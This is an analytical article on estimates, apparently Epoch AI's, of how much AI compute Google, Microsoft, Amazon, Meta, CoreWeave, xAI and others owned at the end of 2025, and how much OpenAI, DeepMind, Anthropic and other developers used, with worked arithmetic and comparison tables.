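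The test does show that Google could easily have bought less from Nvidia than Meta did, as the analysts say. Google spent $18 billion more than Meta in total, but its TPU program probably cost more than that. Amazon's capital expenditure is even harder to interpret, because it includes warehouses as well as data centers for Amazon's own AI chips.

### Could Google's share be 5% or 15%?

Epoch AI considers it unlikely that Google's share of Nvidia's sales in 2025 was as low as 5% or as high as 15%. The case against 5% is stronger, mainly because of reported orders. By August 2024 Google had reportedly ordered 400,000 GB200s for about $15 billion. In January 2025 The Information reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. Ten billion dollars is about 5% of Nvidia's data-center revenue for 2025, before counting any B300s or Hoppers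 that Google also bought.

Google's order works out at $37,500 per GB200. This is within Epoch AI's price range for a single GPU, so the 400,000 GB200s are probably individual GPUs rather than the two-GPU units that Nvidia also sells under that name. Together they would have a capacity of about 1 million H100e, more than the 0.8 million that Epoch AI thinks Google added in all of 2025. Either Google did not receive the whole order that year or its share was higher than 9%.

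Some customers canceled or delayed orders after GB200 racks overheated, so an order does not prove delivery. But Google would have had to cancel or postpone at least a third of this order and buy almost nothing else from Nvidia for its share to be 5%.

Nvidia's statements suggest that Google did not cut its GPU purchases, even though it was installing many TPUs. The four large cloud companies' share of Nvidia's sales rose from about 45% in mid-2024 to 50% in 2025, so Google's share could have fallen only if the other three had gained even more than Epoch AI estimates. Demand from its cloud customers and the reported TPU shortage also gave Google reasons to keep buying GPUs.

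Epoch AI argues against assigning Google 15% of Nvidia's sales because Google was relying more on its own chips and because such a large share would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta to match their capital spending. The second argument is not very strong. If Google had 15%, Amazon 9% and Oracle 7.5%, Microsoft would have 18.5% of the four companies' 50%. That is less than the 21% Epoch AI adopted but slightly more than the 18% it estimated from Microsoft's capital expenditure. The growth of Google's TPU program and the size of the reported order are better evidence against 15%. A share that large would mean Google spent about twice what the order was worth.

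### From a share of revenue to a number of GPUs

Google's share of Nvidia's revenue is not exactly its share of Nvidia's chips, because large buyers pay less. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay around 5–10% less for Hopper and Blackwell servers than smaller cloud companies do. To correct for this, let P be the full price, d the hyperscalers' discount and h their share of the market. Hyperscalers pay P × (1 − d) per chip and everyone else pays P, so the average price is:

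h × P × (1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P × (1 − h × d)

Dividing Nvidia's revenue by this average price gives the right total number of chips but too few for the hyperscalers. The number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the average buyer, is the average price divided by their own price:

P × (1 − h × d) ÷ (P × (1 − d)) = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h = 50%, the correction is:

- for d = 5%: (1 − 0.025) ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 0.975 ÷ 0.95 = 1.03
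- for d = 10%: (1 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06

The correction is smaller than the discount because the hyperscalers' purchases already pull down the average price. If they bought every chip, h would be 100% and there would be nothing to correct. h should strictly be their share of the chips rather than of the revenue, but at these values the difference is well under 1%. With this correction, a hyperscaler with 9% of the revenue gets between 9.2% and 9.5% of the chips. The formula applies the same discount to all hyperscalers, although Google may have negotiated a better or worse price than Microsoft.

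Epoch AI also assumes that Google bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. This could matter more than the discount. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices, $10 billion buys about 390,000 H100e in Hopper chips but 680,000 H100e in Blackwell GB200s. The estimate of Google's capacity is therefore too low if Google moved to Blackwell earlier than the average customer, and too high if it moved later.

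The chips that Nvidia designed for China, such as the H20, have to be subtracted from the total first, because US hyperscalers have no use for these slower versions. Subtracting them raises Google's share of the rest. From February 2024 to April 2025 the H20 brought in about 13% of revenue, so a customer that accounted for 8% of all revenue accounted for 8% ÷ 0.87, or 9.2%, of the revenue from other chips.

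A rough calculation gives about the same result as Epoch AI's model. Of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, Chinese customers had officially bought about 0.4 million. Google's 9% share of the remaining 12.6 million is 1.13 million, and the discount correction raises this to about 1.2 million. Epoch AI's median is 1.24 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 955,000 to 1.59 million.

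The top of this interval overlaps with the bottom of Meta's, which runs from 1.43 to 2.38 million H100e of Nvidia chips. The overlap doesn't necessarily make it plausible that Google owns more Nvidia compute than Meta, because, as Epoch AI explains, both intervals include uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales. If Nvidia sold more chips than estimated, both companies probably own more, and Meta would still be ahead unless the estimated shares were also wrong.

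Like some other press reports, the Financial Times' *Google banks on AI edge to catch up to cloud rivals Amazon and Microsoft* gives Google's GPU capacity of 1.3 million H100e as 1.3 million GPUs. Google would own about 750,000 physical GPUs if all those it bought by the end of 2024 were H100s or H200s and all those it bought in 2025 were Blackwell GPUs worth 2.5 H100e each.

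## Google's total and share compared with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

Google owned an estimated 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than any other owner. Microsoft came second with just under 3.5 million, and no other company had more than about half of Google's total. These figures come from Epoch AI's ownership data for the fourth quarter of 2025, the latest quarter in the series. Epoch AI was still using that quarter in its summary of main findings in September 2026.

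| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total | In-house chips | Bought chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 4.3–5.8 million | 25% | TPUs, about 3.8 million | Nvidia, about 1.2 million |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | | 17% | not counted | nearly all Nvidia, some AMD |
| Amazon | roughly 2.5 million | | 12–13% | Trainium2, about 0.9 million | mostly Nvidia |
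| Meta | about 2.3 million | 1.4–2.4 million (Nvidia chips only) | 11% | not counted | mostly Nvidia, some AMD |
| Chinese buyers | just over 1 million | | just over 5% | about 0.6 million, mostly Huawei | Nvidia, about 0.4 million |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | | 5% | none | mostly Nvidia, some AMD |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 811,000–866,000 | 4% | none | Nvidia |
| xAI | about 550,000 | | 3% | none | Nvidia |
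| Everyone else | about 3.2 million | | 16% | | mostly Nvidia |

The shares are fractions of a world total of 20 million H100e. A blank in the interval column doesn't mean the figure is exact. Google's interval combines Epoch AI's separate intervals for TPUs and Nvidia chips, on the assumption that their errors are independent. This is reasonable because the TPU estimate is based on Broadcom's revenue and the Nvidia chip estimate on Nvidia's.

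"Chinese buyers" includes every company based in mainland China, so for this group "in-house" means designed in China. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as their main source of computing power, at least by rated speed.

Neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, probably own much of the compute in the "everyone else" row. Many are also part of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the US promote but companies usually own. Epoch AI reports that sovereign AI brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. The row also includes Tesla, which told investors it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

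### How secure Google's lead is

Google leads because of its TPUs. It has less Nvidia capacity than Microsoft, Meta and probably Amazon, and only slightly more than Oracle.

Even so, an error in the TPU count is unlikely to move Google out of first place. If its TPUs amounted to 3.1 million H100e, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, its total would still be about 4.3 million, 0.8 million more than Microsoft's.

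Microsoft could also have more compute than estimated, but it could have moved ahead of Google only if several estimates were wrong in its favor at once. To match Google, it would need about 45% more Nvidia chips and would account for about 30% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, instead of the 21% that Epoch AI estimates. In 2025, a 30% share would have cost about $60 billion, more than half of Microsoft's capital expenditure of roughly $110 billion. It would also leave only about 20% for Amazon, Google and Oracle combined, since Nvidia said the four companies together made up about half of its data-center sales.

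An error in Nvidia's total sales would matter less, because it would affect the estimates for both companies. If Nvidia had sold 10% more chips than estimated, the gap of 1.5 million H100e between them would shrink by only about 0.2 million.

The relative ranking of Amazon and Meta is much less certain. Their estimates differ by about 0.2 million H100e, while the interval for Meta's Nvidia chips alone is almost 1 million H100e wide.

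AMD's chips add a little more uncertainty for Meta. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about 50% of AMD's main AI chip in 2024, Microsoft about 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI treats the two largest shares as high-end estimates, because it would be unusual for two buyers to take 80% of the market. For 2025 it puts Meta's share at 30–60%. AMD shipped 226,000 H100e in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. If Meta's share was the same for all of AMD's AI chips, it would have received about 70,000 to 135,000 of them. The difference between those two figures is about 3% of Meta's total compute.

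### Amazon's disclosure

For most owners in the table, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's sales and estimates each buyer's share. It can count Amazon's own chips more directly, from the company's disclosure of 1.4 million Trainium2s, at 0.66 H100e each:

1.4 million × 0.66 = 0.92 million H100e

Epoch AI assigns all of them to Amazon because it knows of no direct sales to other companies. Its earlier count of 2.5 million would have put Amazon at about 3.2 million H100e, close to Microsoft. Most of Amazon's remaining compute comes from Nvidia chips, so its total still depends partly on how Nvidia's sales were divided among buyers, which is uncertain.

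### Converting CoreWeave's megawatts

CoreWeave is the largest neocloud by a wide margin. It publishes its power capacity more often than its GPU count. Epoch AI uses the years with both figures to work out how much power each GPU needs, then estimates the 2025 GPU count from power capacity alone.

CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. The increase gives:

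290 megawatts ÷ 197,000 GPUs = 1,472 watts per GPU

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. The rest of the power goes to other parts of the servers and to equipment such as network switches. Nearly all the GPUs that CoreWeave added in 2024 were H100s or H200s, so each counts as one H100e.

CoreWeave added another 490 megawatts of capacity in 2025, bringing its total to 850, but didn't publish a new GPU count. By then it was also installing Blackwell GPUs, which use more power and are much faster. Epoch AI estimates 2,080 watts for each B200 and 2,258 for each B300, including the other equipment. It assumes that CoreWeave bought roughly the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China and installed them after a delay that falls from one quarter to about five weeks by the end of the year.

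A simplified version shows how the conversion works. Suppose 20% of the new power was for Hoppers and 80% for Blackwells, with equal numbers of B200s and B300s. A Blackwell then needs 2,169 watts on average and is worth about 2.5 H100e:

- Hoppers: 98 megawatts ÷ 1,472 watts = 66,600 GPUs, or 66,600 H100e
- Blackwells: 392 megawatts ÷ 2,169 watts = 180,700 GPUs, or about 452,000 H100e

Together with the roughly 249,000 Hoppers from earlier years, CoreWeave would have about 767,000 H100e in operation. Epoch AI's full model gives 781,000.

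The same 490 megawatts would support 333,000 H100e if all the new chips were Hoppers and about 565,000 if they were all Blackwells. Converting megawatts into computing capacity therefore requires knowing roughly when the owner bought its chips.

Epoch AI then adds chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed, which brings the total to 852,000 H100e. This addition is almost certainly 79,000 H100e, although Epoch AI's methodology describes it as 79,000 GPUs. That many GPUs, mostly Blackwells, would add almost 200,000 H100e and bring CoreWeave's total close to a million.

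Two checks support the estimate of CoreWeave's chips in operation. Renting them out at typical prices, with 80% of the capacity in use, would have brought in about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The second check uses OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which has about 510,000 H100e and 590 megawatts for computing equipment, or 864 H100e per megawatt. At the same ratio, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would power 734,000 H100e.

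The second check is weaker than it looks. Abilene uses Blackwells, and the power figures for CoreWeave imply about 1,150 H100e per megawatt for those chips. If Abilene had reached that ratio, the check would have put CoreWeave at almost a million H100e, even though much of CoreWeave's equipment is older than Blackwells.

CoreWeave's 90% interval is also probably too narrow. The model varies Nvidia's sales, the installation delay and the power each Blackwell needs, but it always assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's customers overall. CoreWeave may have received Blackwells earlier than the average customer, which would give it more computing capacity than estimated.

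### Counting xAI's chips from its data centers

xAI, the AI developer that merged with SpaceX, keeps nearly all its chips at two sites in the Memphis area, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Epoch AI tracks large data centers with satellite images and permits, which help it estimate their power capacity and when each part of a site is finished. It combines this with xAI's statements about which chips it installed.

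By this method, Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. It later reached about 300,000. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, so Colossus 2 had roughly 250,000.

The data-center method works well for xAI because xAI has so few sites. Google's chips are spread across many data centers, and Epoch AI's records cover only a minority of the world's AI compute. Even with a complete list of Google's sites, an estimator would still need to know how much of each site's power went to TPUs, GPUs and ordinary servers.

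This method usually gives a lower total than counting sales because it counts chips only once they start running. Epoch AI makes one exception for xAI and counts some B200s at Colossus 2 from their arrival, shortly before they went into operation. It leaves out a smaller data center in Atlanta with about 12,000 GPUs, but it credits xAI with all of Colossus 2, although outside investors own part of the site.

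Epoch AI also says in its methodology that xAI has between a seventh and a quarter as much Nvidia compute as each of the four biggest hyperscalers. For Google, this conflicts with Epoch AI's other figures, in which xAI's 550,000 H100e is 44% of Google's 1.24 million H100e of Nvidia chips.

xAI's figure may be especially out of date. The company planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and by November Epoch AI described the site as the world's largest AI data center. Having the largest site doesn't mean having the most compute, however. When Colossus 1 took the record from Google's Papillion site in September 2024, its 100,000 H100e was still far less than Google's total.

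### What the world's total includes

The world total of 20 million H100e includes chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. It excludes chips that Meta and Microsoft designed themselves and chips that Nvidia had made but not sold.

At the end of 2025 Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion, or about 30% of its recent quarterly sales. It is unclear how many chips this represents, because inventory can include parts and unfinished products. A rough estimate is 30% of the 2.96 million H100e that Nvidia shipped in the fourth quarter, or about 0.9 million. Adding that to the world total would lower Google's share from 25% to 24%. It makes sense to leave these chips out, though, because they can't be used for computing while they are in a warehouse.

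Meta's own chips probably had even less effect on Google's share through 2025. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands, but they are much less powerful than Nvidia's best GPUs. If it had 500,000 and each was worth 0.2 H100e, they would add 100,000 H100e to the world total and reduce Google's share by about a tenth of a percentage point. Leaving them out will matter more in 2026. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom's shipments of custom chips for Meta and OpenAI are increasing.

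### Chips smuggled to China

Epoch AI's headline figure for China includes only chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. Chinese companies had officially bought only about 400,000 H100e from Nvidia since 2022, so they may have obtained more through smuggling than through official purchases.

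Adding the smuggled chips to the world total would reduce Google's share slightly:

- with 300,000 more: 5 ÷ 20.3 = 24.6%
- with 1.6 million more: 5 ÷ 21.6 = 23.1%

But this would count the chips twice, because Nvidia sold them to someone before they reached China, so its revenue and the world total already include them. Epoch AI thinks most went through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies, which are in the "everyone else" row, so it is better to move them from that row to China. Google's share then stays at 25%, while China's rises from just over 5% to between 7% and 13%. Google's share would change only if some of the chips assigned to Google had really gone to China, which Epoch AI assumes did not happen.

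The range is wide because the evidence is indirect. Grunewald and Fist, whose earlier work Epoch AI cites, estimated that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024. US prosecutors have since accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of illegally shipping at least $500 million, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion, of Nvidia servers to China.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At Nvidia's 2025 prices, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 125,000 H100e in Hoppers or 220,000 in Blackwells. The real number could be lower, since the servers contain other parts and smugglers charge extra. Both figures are below the bottom of Epoch AI's range, so reaching it would require chips from other routes too.

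In October 2026, Epoch AI launched a separate database that uses customs records to estimate where chips ended up. It estimates that about 10% of the AI compute since 2022 is in China, including chips made there, and 72% is in the United States. These figures measure location rather than ownership, and a Chinese company can own chips in another country, but 10% is near the middle of the 7–13% range.

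### The estimates since 2024

Epoch AI estimated in October 2024 that Google had the most AI compute, counting chips through the middle of that year. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, gives Epoch's totals as 1.24 million H100 equivalents for Google, 660,000 for Microsoft, 400,000 for Meta and 290,000 for Amazon.

Voronoi also says that Google's total included 320,000 TPUs, but this was probably the figure for its Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimated that the TPUs alone amounted to at least 600,000 H100e. It also estimated that Google had bought roughly 5–12% of the 3 million or so H100e that Nvidia had sold, or 150,000 to 360,000. If Nvidia chips made up 320,000 H100e of Google's total, TPUs made up about 920,000.

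The estimates of 1.24 million and 5 million used different methods, so the quadrupling of Google's compute they suggest over a year and a half may not be accurate. Epoch AI originally compared chips by 16-bit speed, which favors the TPU v4. It also treated all of Nvidia's 2022 sales as A100s and all later sales as H100s.

The first TPU count drew on two research firms. TechInsights used the revenue of Broadcom and memory suppliers to estimate how many TPUs had been made. SemiAnalysis reported that Google had millions of TPUs in data centers drawing more than 1 gigawatt, which Epoch AI converted to about 650,000 H100e by assuming they were as energy-efficient as the TPU v4. The current method adds up purchases by quarter, which gives about 920,000 H100e of TPUs at the end of 2024. The first count appears to show Google reaching that number half a year earlier. Under the current method, Google's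 total compute grew even faster than the comparison suggests, from about 1.35 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 5 million at the end of 2025.

The first estimate also didn't include a world total. It covered only Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs, which together came to about 3.9 million H100e if the TPUs were worth 920,000. Google had 32% of that. At the end of 2025 Google had about 30% of the same two categories, so comparing 32% with the headline 25% would greatly exaggerate the fall in its share.

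Epoch AI published its first world total, 15 million H100e, in January 2026. That total covered chips through the third quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI now puts it at about 16 million, so the increase to 20 million in April was mostly due to new chips.

Epoch AI has also revised its estimate of the five US hyperscalers' combined share of the world's compute. It first reported about two-thirds, up from roughly 60% at the start of 2024, and now gives 71%, up from 63%. The correction for Oracle's double-counted chips probably explains most of the difference. If the five companies owned 14.2 million H100e, they held 68% of the inflated total of 21 million and 71% of the corrected total.

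### Chips held and chips delivered

Google's 25% is its share of all the chips counted since 2022. Its share of the chips delivered in 2025 was higher, at about 28%. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled that year, which implies that it started the year at about 6.7 million H100e and that suppliers delivered another 13.3 million. Google added about 3.7 million H100e, of which 2.9 million were TPUs and 0.8 million were Nvidia chips.

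| | Google | World | Google's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held at end of 2024 | 1.35 million H100e | 6.7 million H100e | 20% |
| Delivered in 2025 | 3.7 million H100e | 13.3 million H100e | 28% |
| Held at end of 2025 | 5 million H100e | 20 million H100e | 25% |

Google's share therefore rose by about five percentage points in 2025. "Tripled" is a rounded figure, but the share would still have risen if the stock had grown by a factor of 2.8 or 3.2. Google would have started the year with 19% or 22%, respectively.

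The last quarter of 2025 fits this pattern. Voronoi lists shipments of 2.96 million H100 equivalents for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google's TPUs, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. TPUs were 22% of the total. If Google also bought 8% of Nvidia's chips, it received about 27% of the computing power shipped that quarter.

TPUs' share probably stopped rising in 2026. The world had about 12 million H100e in mid-2025. Epoch AI found that this stock grew 2.6-fold over the next year, which gives about 31 million in mid-2026. Suppliers therefore delivered about 11 million in the first half of 2026. TPUs made up around 1.9 million of these, or 17%, compared with 22% in 2025.

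If Google still bought 8% of Nvidia's chips, its TPU and GPU total would be about 2.5 million H100e. But some of the TPUs went to Anthropic, which Epoch AI expects to own 10–20% of 2026 production. Subtracting the same proportion of TPUs leaves Google with 2.1 to 2.3 million H100e, or about a fifth of the new chips. Its share of the world's stock would then have fallen to about 23% by the middle of the year.

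TPU shipments doubled to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI, the capacity sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued from the 4.5 million H100e delivered in the last quarter of 2025, suppliers delivered about 9 million in the third quarter, and TPUs were again about 22% of the total. Google also bought Nvidia chips, and some of the TPUs went to Anthropic, so Google would have received roughly a quarter of the new capacity. That would be enough to stop its share of the world's AI compute from falling further, but not to raise it much.

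Google's share of Nvidia's sales is the least certain input for 2026. If it had been 12% instead of 8%, Google would have received about 0.3 million more H100e in the first half of the year and would have held about 24% of the world's stock instead of 23%.

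## Chips Google owns, rents out and sells

Google's 5 million H100e include chips that other companies use, because Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out. OpenAI uses more AI compute than almost anyone, but it has no row in the ownership table because it rents nearly all its chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

The rule also affects comparisons between owners. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Microsoft rents some of the compute it gets from neoclouds to its own customers. Crediting Microsoft with 72% of the chips CoreWeave had in operation would add about 560,000 H100e to Microsoft's total of just under 3.5 million, still well behind Google's. Meta, another large owner, has reportedly agreed to pay Google $10 billion over six years for cloud computing.

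Google uses its chips for three main purposes. It rents them to cloud customers, gives them to Google DeepMind to build and run the Gemini models, and uses them to run AI in its other products, such as the recommender systems that choose which advertisements people see.

### How much compute OpenAI uses

In September 2026 Epoch AI published separate estimates of how much compute five AI developers use for research, training and inference. Epoch AI counts chips that are running and available to the developer, even if some are idle at times. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only US developers so far, partly because Epoch AI's researchers know the US industry best.

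The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's own figures for electrical power, which were 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these to H100e much as it did CoreWeave's. One megawatt supports about 690 H100e in Hopper GPUs or 1,210 in GB200s.

Here too, Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips added each year matched what Nvidia was selling, this time with a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. By the end of 2025 this gives roughly three Hoppers for every two Blackwells, or about 945 H100e per megawatt:

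1,900 megawatts × 945 = 1.8 million H100e

The full model also includes OpenAI's older, less efficient A100s and allows for errors in the power figures. Its median estimates are 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled each year, and its computing capacity grew about fourfold each year because the newer chips do more work per watt.

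The largest uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI considers it 90% likely that the figure covers only computing equipment. If it also includes cooling and other building systems, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e. OpenAI's spending supports the higher estimate. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which at typical rental prices would have given it about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year. The two methods agree less well for 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, about 30% more than the power method.

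Nvidia's annual report also says "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from its customers. OpenAI describes itself this way. The report doesn't give the amount, so it can't confirm the estimate.

### Users and owners compared

The first three columns of figures in the table are Epoch AI's estimates of use. The last is the compute that each developer or its parent company owns. All figures are in H100e.

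| Developer | Used, end of 2024 | Used, end of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Owned by the developer or its parent, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | very little |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | about 5 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | very little |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.0 million | 0.61–1.64 million | about 2.3 million |
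| xAI | 203,000 | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | about 0.55 million |

Google owns far more AI compute than any other company, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind use nearly the same amount. OpenAI's median estimate for 2025 is 10% higher than DeepMind's, but its whole interval lies inside DeepMind's, so either lab is about equally likely to have used more. A year earlier, DeepMind's median was slightly higher. Anthropic was probably third, using more compute than Meta's lab, although it owned hardly any chips and Meta owned 2.3 million H100e.

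The estimate for Anthropic is less certain than the one for OpenAI because Anthropic has not published its power capacity. Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, so Epoch AI uses a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assigns about half of the power to Amazon's Trainium2 chips and the rest to Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, for an average of 865 H100e per megawatt. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the result by only 15%.

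Anthropic's spending suggests a lower figure. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent, while the memo puts its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it probably paid less per chip, because Trainium2s and TPUs are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's GPUs.

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures also differ in what they include. Epoch AI counts the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell access to Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for them. These chips are roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models but pays for the chips itself, so Epoch AI leaves them out. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, to about 2.2 million H100e, which would put it clearly ahead of DeepMind's median.

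Epoch AI estimates that about 1.7 million of Meta's H100e were running and that Meta's lab had roughly half of them, while recommender systems and other uses took the rest. It adds about 90,000 H100e to the lab's total for chips that Meta may have rented. The xAI estimate is the most certain because nearly all of xAI's chips are at the two Colossus sites. Epoch AI's methodology gives a slightly higher median, 635,000, than its announcement.

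### Estimating Google DeepMind's part

Google doesn't publish DeepMind's compute in any unit, so Epoch AI works down from Google's total:

DeepMind's compute = H100e that Google owns × fraction in operation × DeepMind's share

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 = 1.58 million H100e

The best evidence on DeepMind's share is a statement by Alphabet's chief financial officer that about half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to Google Cloud in 2025. It isn't clear whether she was measuring power, money or computing speed. DeepMind's share also isn't simply the other half, because Google Cloud sells Gemini to businesses, and Google's search and advertising divisions use some of the internal half. Epoch AI gives DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

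0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Applied to the 3.4 million H100e that Google had in operation, these percentages give the following split.

| Use of Google's chips, end of 2025 | Part of total | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's research and training, and Gemini for consumers | 28.5% | 1.0 million |
| Gemini for businesses, through Google Cloud | 17.5% | 0.6 million |
| Other cloud business, including rentals to Anthropic | 32.5% | 1.1 million |
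| Google's other internal uses | 21.5% | 0.7 million |

By this split, Google's own work and Gemini used about 2.3 million H100e, so Google as a whole probably used more compute than OpenAI even if DeepMind did not. The figure in the third row is large enough to include Anthropic's use. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 650,000 H100e of chips other than Trainium2, some of which were Nvidia GPUs rented from Amazon.

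The 35% figure is based partly on a comparison with competitors. Epoch AI believes that Google sold less AI to businesses than OpenAI or Anthropic did, and Anthropic probably used under 1 million H100e for all its inference. Gemini for businesses therefore probably also needed less than 1 million H100e, or at most about half of Google Cloud's compute.

For the internal half, Epoch AI looks at what Alphabet spends on shared AI research. Alphabet reports this within a category called "Alphabet-level activities", which cost $16.8 billion in 2025 and also includes some legal, administrative and charitable expenses. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year. By the end of 2025 Alphabet was probably spending on AI research at a rate of $15–20 billion a year. If half of that paid for compute, at a cost to Google of about $1 per H100e-hour, it would cover:

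$8.75 billion ÷ ($1 × 8,760 hours) = 1.0 million H100e

This is for research alone, before any inference, and Epoch AI thinks it may be too high.

SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training takes roughly 40% of all Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement. If half of the compute goes to the cloud business and 40% to training, only 10% is left for Gemini's consumer services, search, advertising and everything else. Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, and some analysts estimate that Meta uses around half of its AI compute for recommender systems. These figures are a good reason not to set DeepMind's internal share much above 57%.

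The DeepMind estimate is weaker than the OpenAI estimate because so much of it is judgment. OpenAI published its total power, and Epoch AI only has to convert it. For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts from an outside estimate of Google's chips and multiplies it by several shares. Google has disclosed only one of these, the roughly half that goes to the cloud. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's overall share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. For 2024, when Google didn't disclose the cloud share either, Epoch AI calls its range of 25% to 75% a "fairly unprincipled guess".

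The near tie between DeepMind and OpenAI depends on how quickly Google installs its chips as well as on how it divides them. In May 2026 Epoch AI assumed that installation took one quarter and estimated that Google had about 4 million H100e running at the end of 2025. The September model allows for delays of up to two quarters and uses 3.4 million. With the May figure and the same 46% share, DeepMind would have had 1.84 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI.

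### The leading developers' share of the world's compute

OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to a tentative estimate that Epoch AI published in May 2026. The range comes mostly from uncertainty about installation delays. If the delay was one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running worldwide, and OpenAI's 1.74 million made up 11% of them. If it was two quarters, the total was about 12 million, and OpenAI's share was 14.5%.

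The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world's 16 million. With the longer delay, DeepMind and Meta's lab would also have had fewer chips running, and the five would have used about 5.6 million of 12 million, or 47%. So they probably used less than half of the world's compute either way. DeepMind used around 10%, compared with the 25% that Google owned.

Epoch AI doesn't divide up the rest, but suggests that much of it went to smaller AI developers, companies running open-weight models, recommender systems, and AI for images, video, biology and robotics.

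OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares are probably growing. If the two companies' compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their combined share doubles in about two and a half years. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month.

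Google has also signed a deal to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026, according to Epoch AI. If the GPUs are Blackwells, their capacity is about 280,000 H100e, which counts toward SpaceX's total rather than Google's. The price would then be about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than three times what Epoch AI thinks Meta paid for rented chips in late 2025. Google probably wouldn't pay that much if it had spare chips.

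### TPUs that belong to other companies

In 2026 Anthropic began buying TPUs as well as renting them. Broadcom said that Anthropic placed $21 billion of orders for TPU v7s in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI assumes that deliveries began in 2026, because Broadcom's executives mentioned only orders when they spoke to investors in December 2025. In March 2026 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company was off to a good start on supplying Anthropic with 1 gigawatt of TPUs that year.

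To convert the gigawatt into chips, Epoch AI allows about 1,700 watts per TPU v7. The chip itself is rated at 960 watts, and the servers and network need the rest:

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 1,700 watts = about 590,000 chips

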